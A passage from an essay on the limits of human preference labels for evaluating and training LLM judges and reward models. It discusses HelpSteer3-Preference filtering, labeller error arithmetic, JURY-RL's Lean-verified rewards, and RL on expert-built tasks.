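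That check works only if the labels come from the people the judge is meant to serve. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. A judge that always picks the short answer agrees with every label from the first group and none from the second. Collecting more votes or rationales from the judge won't reveal this.

Common ways of cleaning preference data make such differences harder to see. For each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most. They dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, because disagreement that large suggested that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. The finished dataset has a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Part of that agreement comes from the filter,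 and a test set built this way contains few of the pairs on which groups differ most.

A judge model may be able to follow a description of what a group wants, which is roughly what RMGAP tests. But somebody still has to supply the description, and the model might follow a wrong one just as readily.

People's preferences can also change after training, and pseudo-labels can't reflect the change. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from models that were popular in August 2024, and people who have since used better models may expect more. A developer would need to collect new human labels from time to time to detect such changes.

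Human labels are a poor measure of success on tasks that people can't judge reliably. Suppose labellers pick the better of two long technical analyses 60% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with their labels on only 58% of pairs (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). A judge that reproduces all their mistakes agrees with every label but is right on only 60% of pairs. A benchmark made from these labels would rank the worse judge first, and training on them would push a good judge towards the labellers' errors.

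People can still define what counts as success. In JURY-RL, a majority vote among the model's attempts selects an answer to a mathematics problem, and Lean, a computer system that checks formal proofs, determines whether that answer earns a reward. Chen and colleagues report first-attempt accuracy comparable to training with true answers. A proof supports the answer only if the formal version of the problem means the same as the original. If the proof fails, the answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to translate the problem or find a proof.

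When no proof is found, JURY-RL penalises the majority answer and shifts the reward towards the others. This makes some sense for a mathematics problem with many possible answers. But a judge choosing between two verdicts on a matter of taste would never have a proof, so the same rule would reward the minority verdict on every split vote.

For practical work without formal proofs, experts can build tasks whose results a program or another model can check. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) used five sets of such tasks, including software engineering and work with business documents. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised scores on twelve benchmarks by 4.5 to 13.8 points. Their employer, Surge AI, has an interest in the result because it sells human-made data and built four of the benchmarks. The experts designed the tasks, whereas earlier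 annotators would have compared finished responses.

Some judgements, such as which of two research plans is safer in the long run, can't be proved or reliably checked. A developer can test the judge on problems that specialists can answer but ordinary labellers would get wrong. Relying on it for problems that even specialists can't answer means assuming it will be as accurate on them, and human labels can't test that assumption.
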